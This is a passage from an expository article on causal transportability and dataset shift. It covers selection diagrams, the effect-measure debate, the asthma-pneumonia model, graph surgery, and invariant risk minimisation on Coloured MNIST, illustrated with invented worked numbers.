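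Conditioning on Z blocks S → Z → Y. Z is also a collider on S → Z ← X → Y, but holding X fixed blocks that path. Z is therefore s-admissible, and the first factor can again come from the trial. The second factor is no longer P*(z), because the drug changes the biomarker. But the diagram has no hidden common cause of X and Z, so New Yorkers who take the drug have the same distribution of biomarker levels as the whole city would have if everyone took it. The second factor is therefore P*(z | x), which comes from New York's records.

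### The same data with three answers

The following invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Z has two values, and half of New Yorkers take the drug.

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug, Los Angeles trial | 70% | 40% |
| Recovery without the drug, Los Angeles trial | 50% | 30% |
| Share of each arm of the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all New Yorkers | 50% | 50% |
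| Share of New Yorkers who take the drug | 40% | 60% |
| Share of New Yorkers who don't | 60% | 40% |

In the trial, 64% of people recovered with the drug and 46% without it, a benefit of 18 percentage points.

In this example, Z = 1 means "under 60". New York has more older people than Los Angeles, so we reweight the two age groups equally. With the drug, 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of patients would recover. Without it, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40% would, so the benefit is 15 percentage points.

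If Z = 1 means "fluent in English" and the language diagram is right, the benefit in New York is 18 points, as in Los Angeles.

If Z = 1 means "low cholesterol", the weights come from the last two rows. The recovery rate would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% with the drug and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% without it, a benefit of 10 percentage points. On this reading, the drug had no effect on cholesterol in Los Angeles but raises it in New York, which the arrow from S to Z allows.

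Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any distribution of X, Y and Z that fits the language diagram also fits the age diagram, so more data on these three variables would not settle which formula to use. Choosing the formula requires knowing what Z is and why it differs between the cities.

### What the completeness result guarantees

Larger diagrams can require many steps, so Bareinboim and Pearl developed an algorithm to carry them out. It breaks the problem into parts, one for each cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes. For each part, it checks whether the trial result carries over directly. If not, it checks whether the target population's records are enough. If neither works, it stops and returns the piece of the graph that caused the failure.

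The algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. If it finds none, there are two models that fit the diagram and all the available data but give different effects in the target population.

The smallest diagram for which this happens has X → Y, a hidden common cause U of X and Y, and S → Y. Suppose U is a coin toss and, outside the trial, people take the drug exactly when their coin lands heads. In Los Angeles, patients recover exactly when their treatment doesn't match their coin, so half of each arm of the trial recovers. In New York, patients either recover only when their treatment matches their coin, or always recover. New York's records would be the same in both cases, because everyone there chose the treatment that matched their coin and recovered. But if the city gave everyone the drug, half would recover in the first case and all would recover in the second.

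Without the hidden common cause, New Yorkers who take the drug are comparable to those who don't, so P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x), and the Los Angeles trial is unnecessary.

The guarantee applies only to what follows from the diagram. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) write in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that if the algorithm finds no answer, none can be obtained without stronger assumptions. The dispute over effect measures, discussed below, is about what those assumptions might be.

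### Choosing variables without a reliable graph

Researchers are rarely sure of the graph, and adjusting for everything that visibly differs between two populations can make their estimates worse. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation of a treatment whose effect was 70 in the study population and 40 in the target population. The researchers estimated the effect in the target population using different sets of variables, and the estimates were unbiased whenever the set included the necessary variable. Adding variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made the estimates noisier, while adding causes of the outcome made them more precise, even if those causes had the same distribution in both populations. The paper therefore recommends looking first for causes of the outcome.

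*Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) describes a method that uses the data alone to search for a set of variables that is s-admissible and also removes all confounding between treatment and outcome in the target population. For such a set, P(y | do(x), z) in the trial must equal P*(y | x, z) in the target population's records. The method calculates how well the records predict the trial's outcomes under each candidate set and converts this into a probability that the set is valid. If no set has a probability above 50%, the method gives no estimate.

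The equality could also hold by accident, if the error from confounding exactly cancelled the error from moving between populations. Lelova and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, which is similar to the faithfulness assumption used in other methods.

They tested the method on a marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, altering part of the data so that no set of variables was valid. When the alteration affected a subgroup containing 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with 50 trial records. When the subgroup contained 15%, it rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 records and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. A rival test at its strictest setting did better on the smaller subgroup, rejecting the set in 9 of 20 runs with 50 records and in all 20 with 300.

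The requirement that the set remove all confounding is hard to meet. All three two-city diagrams contain a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, so the method should give no estimate for any of them, although each has a valid formula. Knowing the graph allows someone to use the trial even when the target population's records are confounded.

### People missing from the trial

The age formula requires a recovery rate from the Los Angeles trial for every age group found in New York. Mehrotra and colleagues call the general condition transport-positivity. Every combination of the adjustment variables that occurs in the target population must have a non-zero chance of appearing in the study and receiving each treatment.

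Suppose the Los Angeles trial excluded people over 80, who make up 10% of New Yorkers. Another 50% are under 60, and 40% are between 60 and 80. If these two groups recover at the same rates as before, they contribute 51 percentage points to New York's recovery rate with the drug and 37 points without it. The over-80s could add anything from 0 to 10 points to each figure. From the trial alone, we can therefore conclude only that the drug's benefit is between 4 and 24 points.

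The diagram is the same whether the trial included a few people over 80 or none, because the arrow S → Z doesn't show whether any group is missing. The theory usually assumes overlap. Lelova and colleagues, for example, assume that every combination of values has a positive probability. The same problem arose with chest X-rays of kinds that were missing from the training data, where reweighting could not help.

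A statistical model can fill the gap by extrapolating. In some of Mehrotra and colleagues' simulations, parts of the target population had few or no counterparts in the study, but the estimates remained unbiased because the model had the correct mathematical form. In a real trial, nobody could check the model's form for patients over 80 without data on them.

### Moving the effect instead of the outcome

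In a Los Angeles trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks, 10% of untreated patients had a heart attack within a year, compared with 5% of treated patients. In New York, 20% of similar patients have one, for unknown reasons. The drug is not yet on sale there, so there are no treated New Yorkers to learn from. The diagram is X → Y ← S. Because no set of variables separates S from Y and there is no data on treated New Yorkers, under this diagram the trial result cannot be transported to New York.

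But suppose the drug halves the risk in both cities. Then the risk for treated New Yorkers is 10%. The arrow from S to Y cannot express the assumption that the cities share a risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it).

The choice of effect measure matters. Each of the following is compatible with the trial:

| If the cities share the | Value in the trial | Risk for treated New Yorkers |
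|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 10% |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 10.6% |
| Risk difference | −5 points | 15% |
| Survival ratio | 1.06 | 15.6% |

(The survival ratio compares the chances of avoiding the outcome, here 95% and 90%.)

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects to a target population*, argue that selection diagrams require too much, because researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. If researchers instead assume that the populations share an effect measure, they only have to account for whatever changes the size of the effect. For codeine's side effects, this might be a gene involved in metabolising the drug, whose variants are distributed differently in Norway and Japan.

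Their most telling example is a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If unmeasured causes of heart disease differ between the trial and another population, a selection diagram gives no prediction for that population, even though most doctors would readily predict that homeopathy doesn't work there either.

They also explain when an effect measure should be stable. Suppose that two probabilities are the same in both populations: the chance that treatment prevents the outcome in someone who would otherwise have it, and the chance that it causes the outcome in someone who would otherwise avoid it. If the treatment never causes the outcome, the populations share a risk ratio. If it never prevents the outcome, they share a survival ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding the outcome with and without treatment. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical trials,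 gives some empirical support for the stability of the risk ratio. It reports that when treatments aim to prevent a bad outcome, risk ratios vary less between studies than survival ratios.

### The defenders' reply

Pearl replied in a short blog post, *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (2019), and then in a full paper with the same title (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020). Cinelli and Pearl use an example from Huitfeldt. In a Los Angeles trial of Russian roulette, 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the control group. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% of people die over the same period. The problem is to predict the death rate in New York if everyone there had to play.

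If the risk ratio were the same in both cities, 87.5% of New Yorkers would die, which is absurd for a revolver with one bullet and six chambers. The diagram X → Y ← S is not enough to determine how many would die. Cinelli and Pearl therefore add two unrecorded causes of death: poor health, H, and bad luck with the revolver, B. S points only at H, since health differs between the cities but revolvers presumably do not. H and B have no arrow between them and no hidden common cause.

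This finer diagram still doesn't permit transport, because nobody has measured H. Cinelli and Pearl also assume that people die if their health kills them, or if they play and have bad luck. In the trial, 99% of people would have survived without playing, and the game killed a further 16.5% of participants. Its chance of killing someone who would otherwise have lived is therefore 16.5/99, or 1/6. In New York, the death rate if everyone played would be 5% + 1/6 × 95% = 20.8%. Assuming that the two cities share a survival ratio of 5/6 gives the same answer.

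Pearl concludes that selection diagrams are indispensable for such problems and protect analysts from unwarranted generalisations. The finer diagram does make the assumptions easier to question. For example, if revolvers in New York had a different number of chambers, S would need an arrow into B. But the answer also depends on the "or" in the equation for Y, which the arrows do not show. Huitfeldt and colleagues are therefore right that the diagram alone is too coarse, though a structural causal model can include what is missing, as Cinelli and Pearl point out. Pearl and Bareinboim had already allowed for this in 2014, when they described their results as a worst-case analysis that could be improved by further assumptions about the form of the relationships.

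Cinelli and Pearl also give bounds that don't assume a treatment works in only one direction. If the heart drug might cause heart attacks in some people, but its chances of saving and harming patients are the same in both cities, then the risk for treated New Yorkers is between 4.4% and 10%.

### Which effect measure to use

It is harder to tell whether a real drug behaves like the revolver. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) revive biostatistician Mindel Sheps's 1958 proposal to use the risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk and the survival ratio for those that increase it. They illustrate this with penicillin for a streptococcal throat infection, which can prevent rheumatic fever but can also cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

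They justify this by arguing that unmeasured traits determine whether a person responds to treatment. Suppose half of all patients have a trait that makes the heart drug fully protective, and that this trait is unrelated to their risk without the drug. The drug then halves the risk in any city where the trait is equally common, so treated New Yorkers have a risk of 10%.

But the direction of the effect does not always determine which measure to use. The paper's classification of switches also includes cases where the absence of a treatment causes the outcome. Suppose the heart drug supplies a missing nutrient, and 5.3% of people in each city have a deficiency severe enough to cause a heart attack. In Los Angeles, correcting the deficiency lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, as in the trial. In New York, it lowers the risk from 20% to only 15.6%, because most heart attacks there have other causes.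 The drug is protective, but the cities share a survival ratio instead of a risk ratio.

Both cases also require the switches to be independent of a person's risk without treatment. This is easy to accept for a revolver but harder for a drug, because people prone to allergic reactions in general may well be more likely to react to penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these assumptions strong and say that researchers must judge them case by case.

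Mehrotra and colleagues show that a causal graph can represent the assumption of a shared effect if a node is added for the effect measure. In their invented example, based loosely on a Finnish trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, researchers want to predict the programme's effect in the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant both affect the risk of decline, and both differ in frequency between the two countries. The programme's risk difference depends only on blood pressure, so the new node has no arrow from the gene, and adjusting for blood pressure is enough. The same adjustment gives the wrong risk ratio. Researchers need to know how the two causes combine before they can leave out the gene's arrow, and Mehrotra and colleagues think that those who are unsure may reasonably adjust for both.

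## Asthma and pneumonia: which causal link has changed

An arrow from the environment node to a variable allows the variable's whole mechanism to change, even if only one of its causes has a different effect in the new environment. A pneumonia study from the mid-1990s provides an example.

Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, a set of readable rules, included the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that this was a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to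 admit might have sent these patients home, even though their risk without hospital care would have been much higher than average.

The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the study's datasets, of 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up a separate risk score for each input. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because doctors also treated these patients earlier or more aggressively.

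### The admission policy

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw a causal graph of this case in which the admission policy is the part that varies. A simple version has the arrows asthma → intensive care → death, asthma → death and E → intensive care. The following invented risks of death are the same at every hospital:

| | In intensive care | Elsewhere |
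|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Patients without asthma | 3% | 12% |

Suppose hospitals send 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, but only 10% of those without it. If 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 25% die outside it, their overall risk of death is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If the corresponding rates for patients without asthma are 3% and 12%, their overall risk is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1%, so asthma appears to be protective. If a new policy sends 10% of both groups to intensive care, the risk with asthma rises to 23%, but a model trained on the old data still predicts 7%.

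Conditioning on both asthma and intensive care blocks every path from E to death, so P(death | asthma, intensive care), shown in the table above, is stable. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a model could have used this distribution if the data had recorded intensive care. A doctor deciding whom to admit does not yet know where a patient will be treated, but could compare the risks in the two columns. This works only if the inputs also include how ill each patient is. Otherwise, severity is a hidden common cause of intensive care and death, and conditioning on intensive care opens the path E → intensive care ← severity → death.

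Caruana and colleagues mention removing asthma from the inputs as one repair, but this does not make the predictions stable. If 10% of patients have asthma, a model with no other inputs would predict a 10.7% risk for everyone. Under the new policy, the average risk is 12.3%, and patients with asthma have more than twice the predicted risk.

### Changes to a mechanism, a mean or a single arrow

Suppose a hospital's chance of sending a patient to intensive care is 5%, plus 10 percentage points if the patient has low blood pressure and 80 points if the patient has asthma. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) distinguishes three ways such a mechanism can change.

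A mechanism shift is any change in P(V | parents of V). The hospital might change all three numbers, or replace the formula with a rule that admits only patients who have both conditions. A mean shift changes only the intercept of a linear equation. The intercept might rise from 5% to 10%, for example, because the hospital has more beds.

An edge-strength shift changes the direct effect of one cause, for example, if the hospital cuts the 80 points for asthma to zero. The exact definition uses the natural direct effect of a cause X on V, which is the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ but V's other causes, W, keep the values they would have had under x. This is written E[V(x′, W(x)) − V(x)], where E[ ] denotes an average.

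The arrow E → intensive care allows all of these changes, but it cannot represent that hospitals differ only in how they respond to asthma. If that is the only difference, patients without asthma are as likely as before to go to intensive care, and their risk of death stays at 11.1%.

To express this, Subbaswamy and colleagues colour the arrows that may change and call them unstable edges. They colour one arrow for an edge-strength shift and every arrow into the variable for a mechanism shift. If the variable has no causes in the graph, they add a node for its mechanism and colour the arrow from that node. They represent a mean shift by an arrow from the environment to the variable, so it looks the same in the graph as any other change in the environment's effect on that variable.

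By their criterion, P(Y | Z) is stable if the mechanism for Y is stable and no open path from Z to Y contains an unstable edge. In the pneumonia graph, the unstable edge is asthma → intensive care. If asthma is the only input, the path asthma → intensive care → death is open, so the prediction may be unstable. Adding intensive care to the inputs blocks this path.

Taken literally, the criterion is too lenient. Suppose a model's only input is age, which affects the risk of death but has no connection with asthma or intensive care. No path from age to death contains the unstable edge, and the mechanism for death is stable, so the model meets the criterion. But the death rate at every age changes with the admission policy. The paper's proof relies on a stricter test, the usual one for a graph with an arrow from E into the variable that each unstable edge points to.

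For predictions that only condition on recorded variables, colouring a single arrow therefore gives no guarantees beyond those given by an arrow from E. The finer notation is useful only for methods that can remove one arrow and keep the others.

### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable predictions into three levels by how precisely each level can remove an unstable edge. To see the difference, we need an example in which some inputs are effects of the outcome.

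Laboratory tests are a common source of unstable predictions. The paper cites a model of patients' risk of dying within three years, for which the timing of a test order was more predictive than the result for 68% of tests. Consider a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a lactate test, and the result. The graph has these arrows:

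- age → sepsis
- sepsis → test, which is unstable because hospitals differ in how readily doctors test patients who show signs of sepsis
- sepsis ← frailty → test, where frailty is unrecorded and has the same effects everywhere
- sepsis → result ← test

Suppose 10% of patients of a certain age have sepsis. Doctors test 80% of patients who have sepsis and 20% of those who don't. Among tested patients, lactate is high in 70% with sepsis and 10% without it. The odds of sepsis start at 1 to 9. Being tested multiplies them by 4 and a high result multiplies them by 7, which gives odds of 28 to 9, or a 76% chance of sepsis.

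Suppose doctors at another hospital ignore signs of sepsis when ordering the test. They still test frail patients more often, so they test 30% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the rest. Being tested now multiplies the odds of sepsis by only 1.5, and the chance of sepsis after a high result is 54%. A model trained at the first hospital would still predict 76%.

| Method | What it uses | Predicted chance of sepsis after a high result |
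|---|---|---|
| No protection | Everything | 76% |
| Conditioning (level 1) | Age | 10% |
| Intervening (level 2) | Age and the result | 44% |
| Counterfactuals (level 3) | Age, the result and the link through frailty | 54% |

At the first level, the only choice is which recorded variables to condition on. The test is a collider and the result is its descendant, so conditioning on either makes the prediction unstable. A stable model therefore has to leave out both and use P(sepsis | age).

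The second level uses the distribution under an intervention on the test, P(sepsis | age, result, do(test)). The intervention deletes both arrows into the test but keeps the arrows leaving the test and sepsis. The prediction is then proportional to P(sepsis | age) × P(result | test, sepsis). This gives odds of 7 to 9, or a probability of 44%, which would be correct at a hospital that tested patients at random. The prediction does not depend on the ordering policy, but it ignores what being tested reveals about frailty.

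At the third level, the model deletes only the unstable arrow from sepsis to the test, using the counterfactual of whether the doctor would have ordered the test if the patient had not had sepsis. For a patient whom the doctor would have tested anyway, the chance of sepsis after a high result is 54%, because the link through frailty remains. Deleting the arrow protects against changes in the effect of sepsis on testing, but not against every change of policy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the chance of sepsis after a high result would be 44%.

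The levels are nested, so any stable prediction at one level can also be written as one at the next. Even if conditioning yields no stable prediction, intervening may still yield one.

### Graph surgery

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) presents the second-level method, called the graph surgery estimator. It starts from a selection diagram and intervenes on every recorded variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. For each subset of the remaining inputs, an algorithm checks whether it can calculate the resulting prediction from ordinary training data, which hidden common causes can prevent. Among the predictions it can calculate, it chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out training-environment data. The algorithm is complete, so if it fails, no stable prediction of this kind exists.

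Surgery can work when conditioning leaves no usable inputs. In the paper's main example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is unrecorded, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but their prescribing policies vary. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Conditioning on either input opens a path from the prescribing policy to cancer, so the only stable prediction is the average rate for everyone. Surgery deletes the arrows into aspirin and can still use P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

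Surgery can produce a stable prediction even when the mechanism for Y itself changes, which no choice of inputs can achieve. It does this by leaving out P(Y), so the prediction can be stable but consistently wrong. For the earlier test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, surgery would give a 90% chance of disease after a positive result at any prevalence, although the true chance is 50% when the prevalence is 10%.

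In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared the three levels using records of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. Their graph is similar to the one in the lactate example, but has recorded age and gender in place of hidden frailty. They reweighted the records to imitate hospitals with different test-ordering policies, changing either only the effect of sepsis on ordering or every coefficient in the policy. For the intervening model, they weighted each training patient by one divided by the probability of the decision the doctor made, whether to test or not. For the counterfactual model, they repeatedly searched for the ordering policy under which the model did worst and adjusted the model to that policy.

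When sepsis had little effect on whether doctors ordered the test, or made an order less likely, all three stable models outperformed one with no protection. The counterfactual model had the best worst-case performance as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But its lead over the intervening model was small, and it did worse than that model on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. (Which model is best also depends on the size of the shift.)

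These results support the theory only when the graph is right, because the researchers generated the shifts from it. The researchers also did not test removing a single arrow, since the counterfactual model replaced the whole ordering policy.

### What the finer notation requires

In the graph surgery paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues also tried a harder test, using data with a real shift. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on some seasons and testing on another. They assumed that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind changed with the season but that the mechanism for rentals did not. Of the four methods they compared, surgery had the lowest error in three of eight tests and the highest in two. When Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria split the same data by month, surgery's performance was highly unstable. They concluded that the graph or the assumed shift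 might be wrong, and that the mechanism for rentals probably varied too.

At all three levels, a prediction chosen using the graph depends on that graph, and one extra arrow can make a stable prediction unstable. Algorithms can infer parts of a graph from data, but they usually can't distinguish between several graphs that imply the same independences. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest looking for a prediction that is stable in all of them, but there may not be one.

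Counterfactuals require still more. An experiment in which doctors test everyone could show how often a high result means sepsis, but no experiment could show whether a doctor who tested a particular patient with sepsis would also have tested the same patient without it. Answering that requires assumptions about the form of the mechanism, and Subbaswamy and Saria's *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) assumes that all mechanisms are linear. A further difficulty in the lactate example is that, for a new patient who has had the test, the counterfactual depends on whether the patient has sepsis, which the model is supposed to predict.

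In the pneumonia case, the admission policy may not account for the whole pattern. According to the abstract of an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If this fully explained their 7% risk of death, the risk would stay at 7% under the new admission policy, whereas it would rise to 23% if intensive care were the explanation. The dataset's 46 inputs include neither intensive care nor how long patients waited before seeking help, so the data fit both explanations. Hospital records of who went to intensive care would help to distinguish them.

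## Coloured digits: how large the change is

An arrow from the environment node shows that a mechanism may change, but not by how much. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Coloured MNIST, a dataset in which the size of the change is a single number. Researchers still use it to test how well models perform in new environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues started with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 low and 5 to 9 high, then switched a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit according to its final label, red for high and green for low, but used the wrong colour in a share p of the images. The value of p was 20% in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment it was 90%, so the colour usually pointed to the wrong label.

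The graph is shape → label → colour ← E, and the image shows both the shape and the colour. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) draws a coarser version, E → image ← label, and classifies the shift as concept shift, although it is not a pure concept shift because the mix of images changes too. Colour is a collider between E and the label, so P(label | shape) does not vary with E, but P(label | shape, colour) may.

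### When colour is the better guide

A model that uses only colour is right with probability 1 − p, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, because a quarter of the labels are wrong.

| Environment | p | Colour alone | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Second training environment | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test environment | 90% | 10% | 75% |

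When p is below 25%, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and using both is no more accurate than using colour alone. When the two disagree, shape alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for its label, but at p = 10% colour alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for the other label, so the best guess follows the colour. In the test environment, someone who knew p could predict the opposite of what the colour indicates and be right 90% of the time.

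The graph represents the shift but is the same at every value of p, so we can't use it to decide whether to restrict a model to stable inputs. If p rose from 10% to 11%, the restriction would lower accuracy by 14 percentage points. If p rose to 90%, it would raise accuracy from 10% to 75%.

We could estimate p using some unlabelled images from the new environment, by measuring how often shape and colour point to the same label. That share is 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p, which is 70% when p is 10% and 30% when p is 90%. This works like the earlier estimate of a disease's prevalence, and it assumes that a quarter of the labels are still wrong. The methods below are for when no data from the new environment are available.

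### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training data and minimises the average error. On Coloured MNIST, it produced a network that was right 87.4% of the time in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule based on shape and colour could average much more than 85% in training, so the network had probably also memorised some individual images.

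Minimising the error in the worst training environment would not solve the problem, since colour predicts the label better than shape does in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that this approach amounts to weighting the training environments differently.

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input, Φ, for which one classifier, w, is the best possible in every training environment at once. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

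minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each training environment e

Colour fails this condition. The odds that a red digit has a high label are 4 to 1 in the first training environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. For a digit shaped like a 7, the odds are 3 to 1 in both environments. The comparison needs only a record of which environment each image came from. Arjovsky and colleagues see this as an advantage for images, because it is unclear what a causal graph of thousands of pixels would look like.

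Solving the problem exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every candidate representation. The practical version, IRMv1, instead lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies its output by a number w, which stays fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

A non-zero slope means that making all the predictions slightly more or slightly less confident would lower the loss in that environment. The setting λ controls how heavily the method penalises such a slope.

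IRM was right 70.8% of the time in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. An ordinary network given only greyscale images was right 73.0% of the time in the test environment, and the highest accuracy possible from shape alone is 75%.

### Later criticism

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, which is weaker than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines a simplified problem in which shape and colour are each a single bit, and finds that IRMv1 can miss the invariance even in problems this simple, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, find that its performance can also fall sharply when the misleading feature is strongly tied to the label.

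Choosing λ and the other settings is a more practical difficulty. Researchers usually try many values and keep the one that does best on validation data. If these data come from the training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape there too, so the procedure tends to select a model that uses colour. When Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, chose settings by holding out one training environment at a time, accuracy in the reversed environment was 10.0% for ordinary training and 23.1% for IRM.

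*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) also reports that error on the training environments poorly predicts error in the reversed one, and that standard methods that rely on training error fail there. Many studies avoid this problem by using validation data that resemble the test environment. But such data reveal that the colours have reversed, which the model's user is not supposed to know.

Later methods need less information about the environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) presents a method that trains on a sequence of images in which p changes halfway through. Unlike the IRM model in the same comparison, it is not given the point where the change occurs. It searches for a representation in which a distribution-shift detector would find no change. The resulting network represented a digit almost identically whether it was red or green.

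Most of these tests reverse the colours. In *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), for example, p is 10% in training and 90% in the test. Such a test always favours models that ignore colour. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* also includes tests on the two milder environments, where its proposed method was wrong about 28% to 30% of the time. Predicting from colour alone would have been wrong only 10% or 20% of the time.

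### Average and worst-case performance

If p is uncertain, the better choice depends on whether we care about average or worst-case accuracy. The average accuracy of colour is one minus the average p, so colour is better on average when the average p is below 25%. Suppose that p is 10% in nine out of ten new environments and 90% in the tenth. Colour is then right 82% of the time on average, compared with 75% for shape, but in the worst environment colour is right only 10% of the time.

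Subbaswamy and colleagues studied this trade-off in the paper that introduced unstable edges. They simulated a linear model in which one arrow, from the outcome to an input, had a strength of 5 in training and other strengths elsewhere. An unstable predictor used all the inputs, while a stable one removed the influence of the changing arrow. The stable predictor's error was the same at every strength. The unstable predictor's error was lower in a range around 5 but rose rapidly outside it.

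They then drew 1,000 new environments at a time, with strengths normally distributed around 5. For each predictor, they measured how much its error exceeded that of a model that knew the true strength. On average, the unstable predictor did better when the standard deviation of the strengths was below about 3.1. Its worst error was higher than the stable predictor's at every standard deviation they tried.

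A third predictor started from the stable inputs and added back any others expected to reduce the average error. In the worst case, it did as badly as the unstable predictor until the standard deviation reached about 3.3. To choose which inputs to add back, an analyst needs a probability distribution over the strength of the arrow, which the graph does not provide.

The researchers also tested the trade-off on the 17,379 hourly records in the bicycle rental data. They trained models on one season and tested them on the other three, repeating this 100 times for each season. The unstable model used temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had picked as the most stable inputs.

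| Squared error | Unstable model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, highest minus lowest | 105 | 35 |

The models predicted the square root of the number of rentals. The unstable model was better in a typical new season but much less reliable. The comparison somewhat favoured the stable model, because the algorithm that picked its inputs had access to data from all four seasons. Even so, the stable model's error varied considerably between seasons.

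### Four ways to tie colour to the label

Suppose we have decided that worst-case performance matters more and want a model that ignores colour. The right way to train it depends on why colour and label are related. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish four kinds of tie between the label and a nuisance attribute, meaning a feature such as colour that affects the image but does not cause the label. Coloured digits could arise in any of these ways:

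| Tie | How the digits get their colours | Graph | Shape is independent of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | At random, with more red in some environments | no link between label and colour | Whether or not we know the label |
| Causal | According to the label | label → colour | Only given the label |
| Confounded | Each annotator uses one colour and makes particular mistakes | label ← annotator → colour | Only without the label |
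| Selected | At random, but someone discards most images whose colour and label disagree | label → kept ← colour | Only given the label |

In all four cases, shape causes the label. The last column follows from d-separation. With a causal tie, the path shape → label → colour is a chain, and knowing the label blocks it. With a confounded tie, the label is a collider on shape → label ← annotator → colour, so knowing the label opens the path. For example, if the annotator who uses red often labels low digits high, then among digits labelled high, red ones are more likely than green ones to be shaped like low digits.

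Many training methods add a penalty that forces the model's internal representation to satisfy one of these independences. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence is right for every kind of tie. In Coloured MNIST, where the tie is causal, shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of images when p is 10%, so a representation forced to be independent of colour would lose useful information about shape. Requiring independence only among images with the same label avoids this.

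Their own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), asks the user what kind of tie each attribute has and applies the matching penalty. They compared it with ordinary training and 14 other methods on three datasets:

- Coloured MNIST, alone and combined with rotation. The digits were turned by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test.
- Photographs of five types of toy. Lighting was tied to the type of toy in training but not in the test, and the camera angle varied independently.
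- Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto backgrounds that usually matched. In a harder version, the weather also changed.

| Accuracy in the test environment | Ordinary training | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% (IRM) | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% (IRM) | 85.4% |
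| Toys: camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
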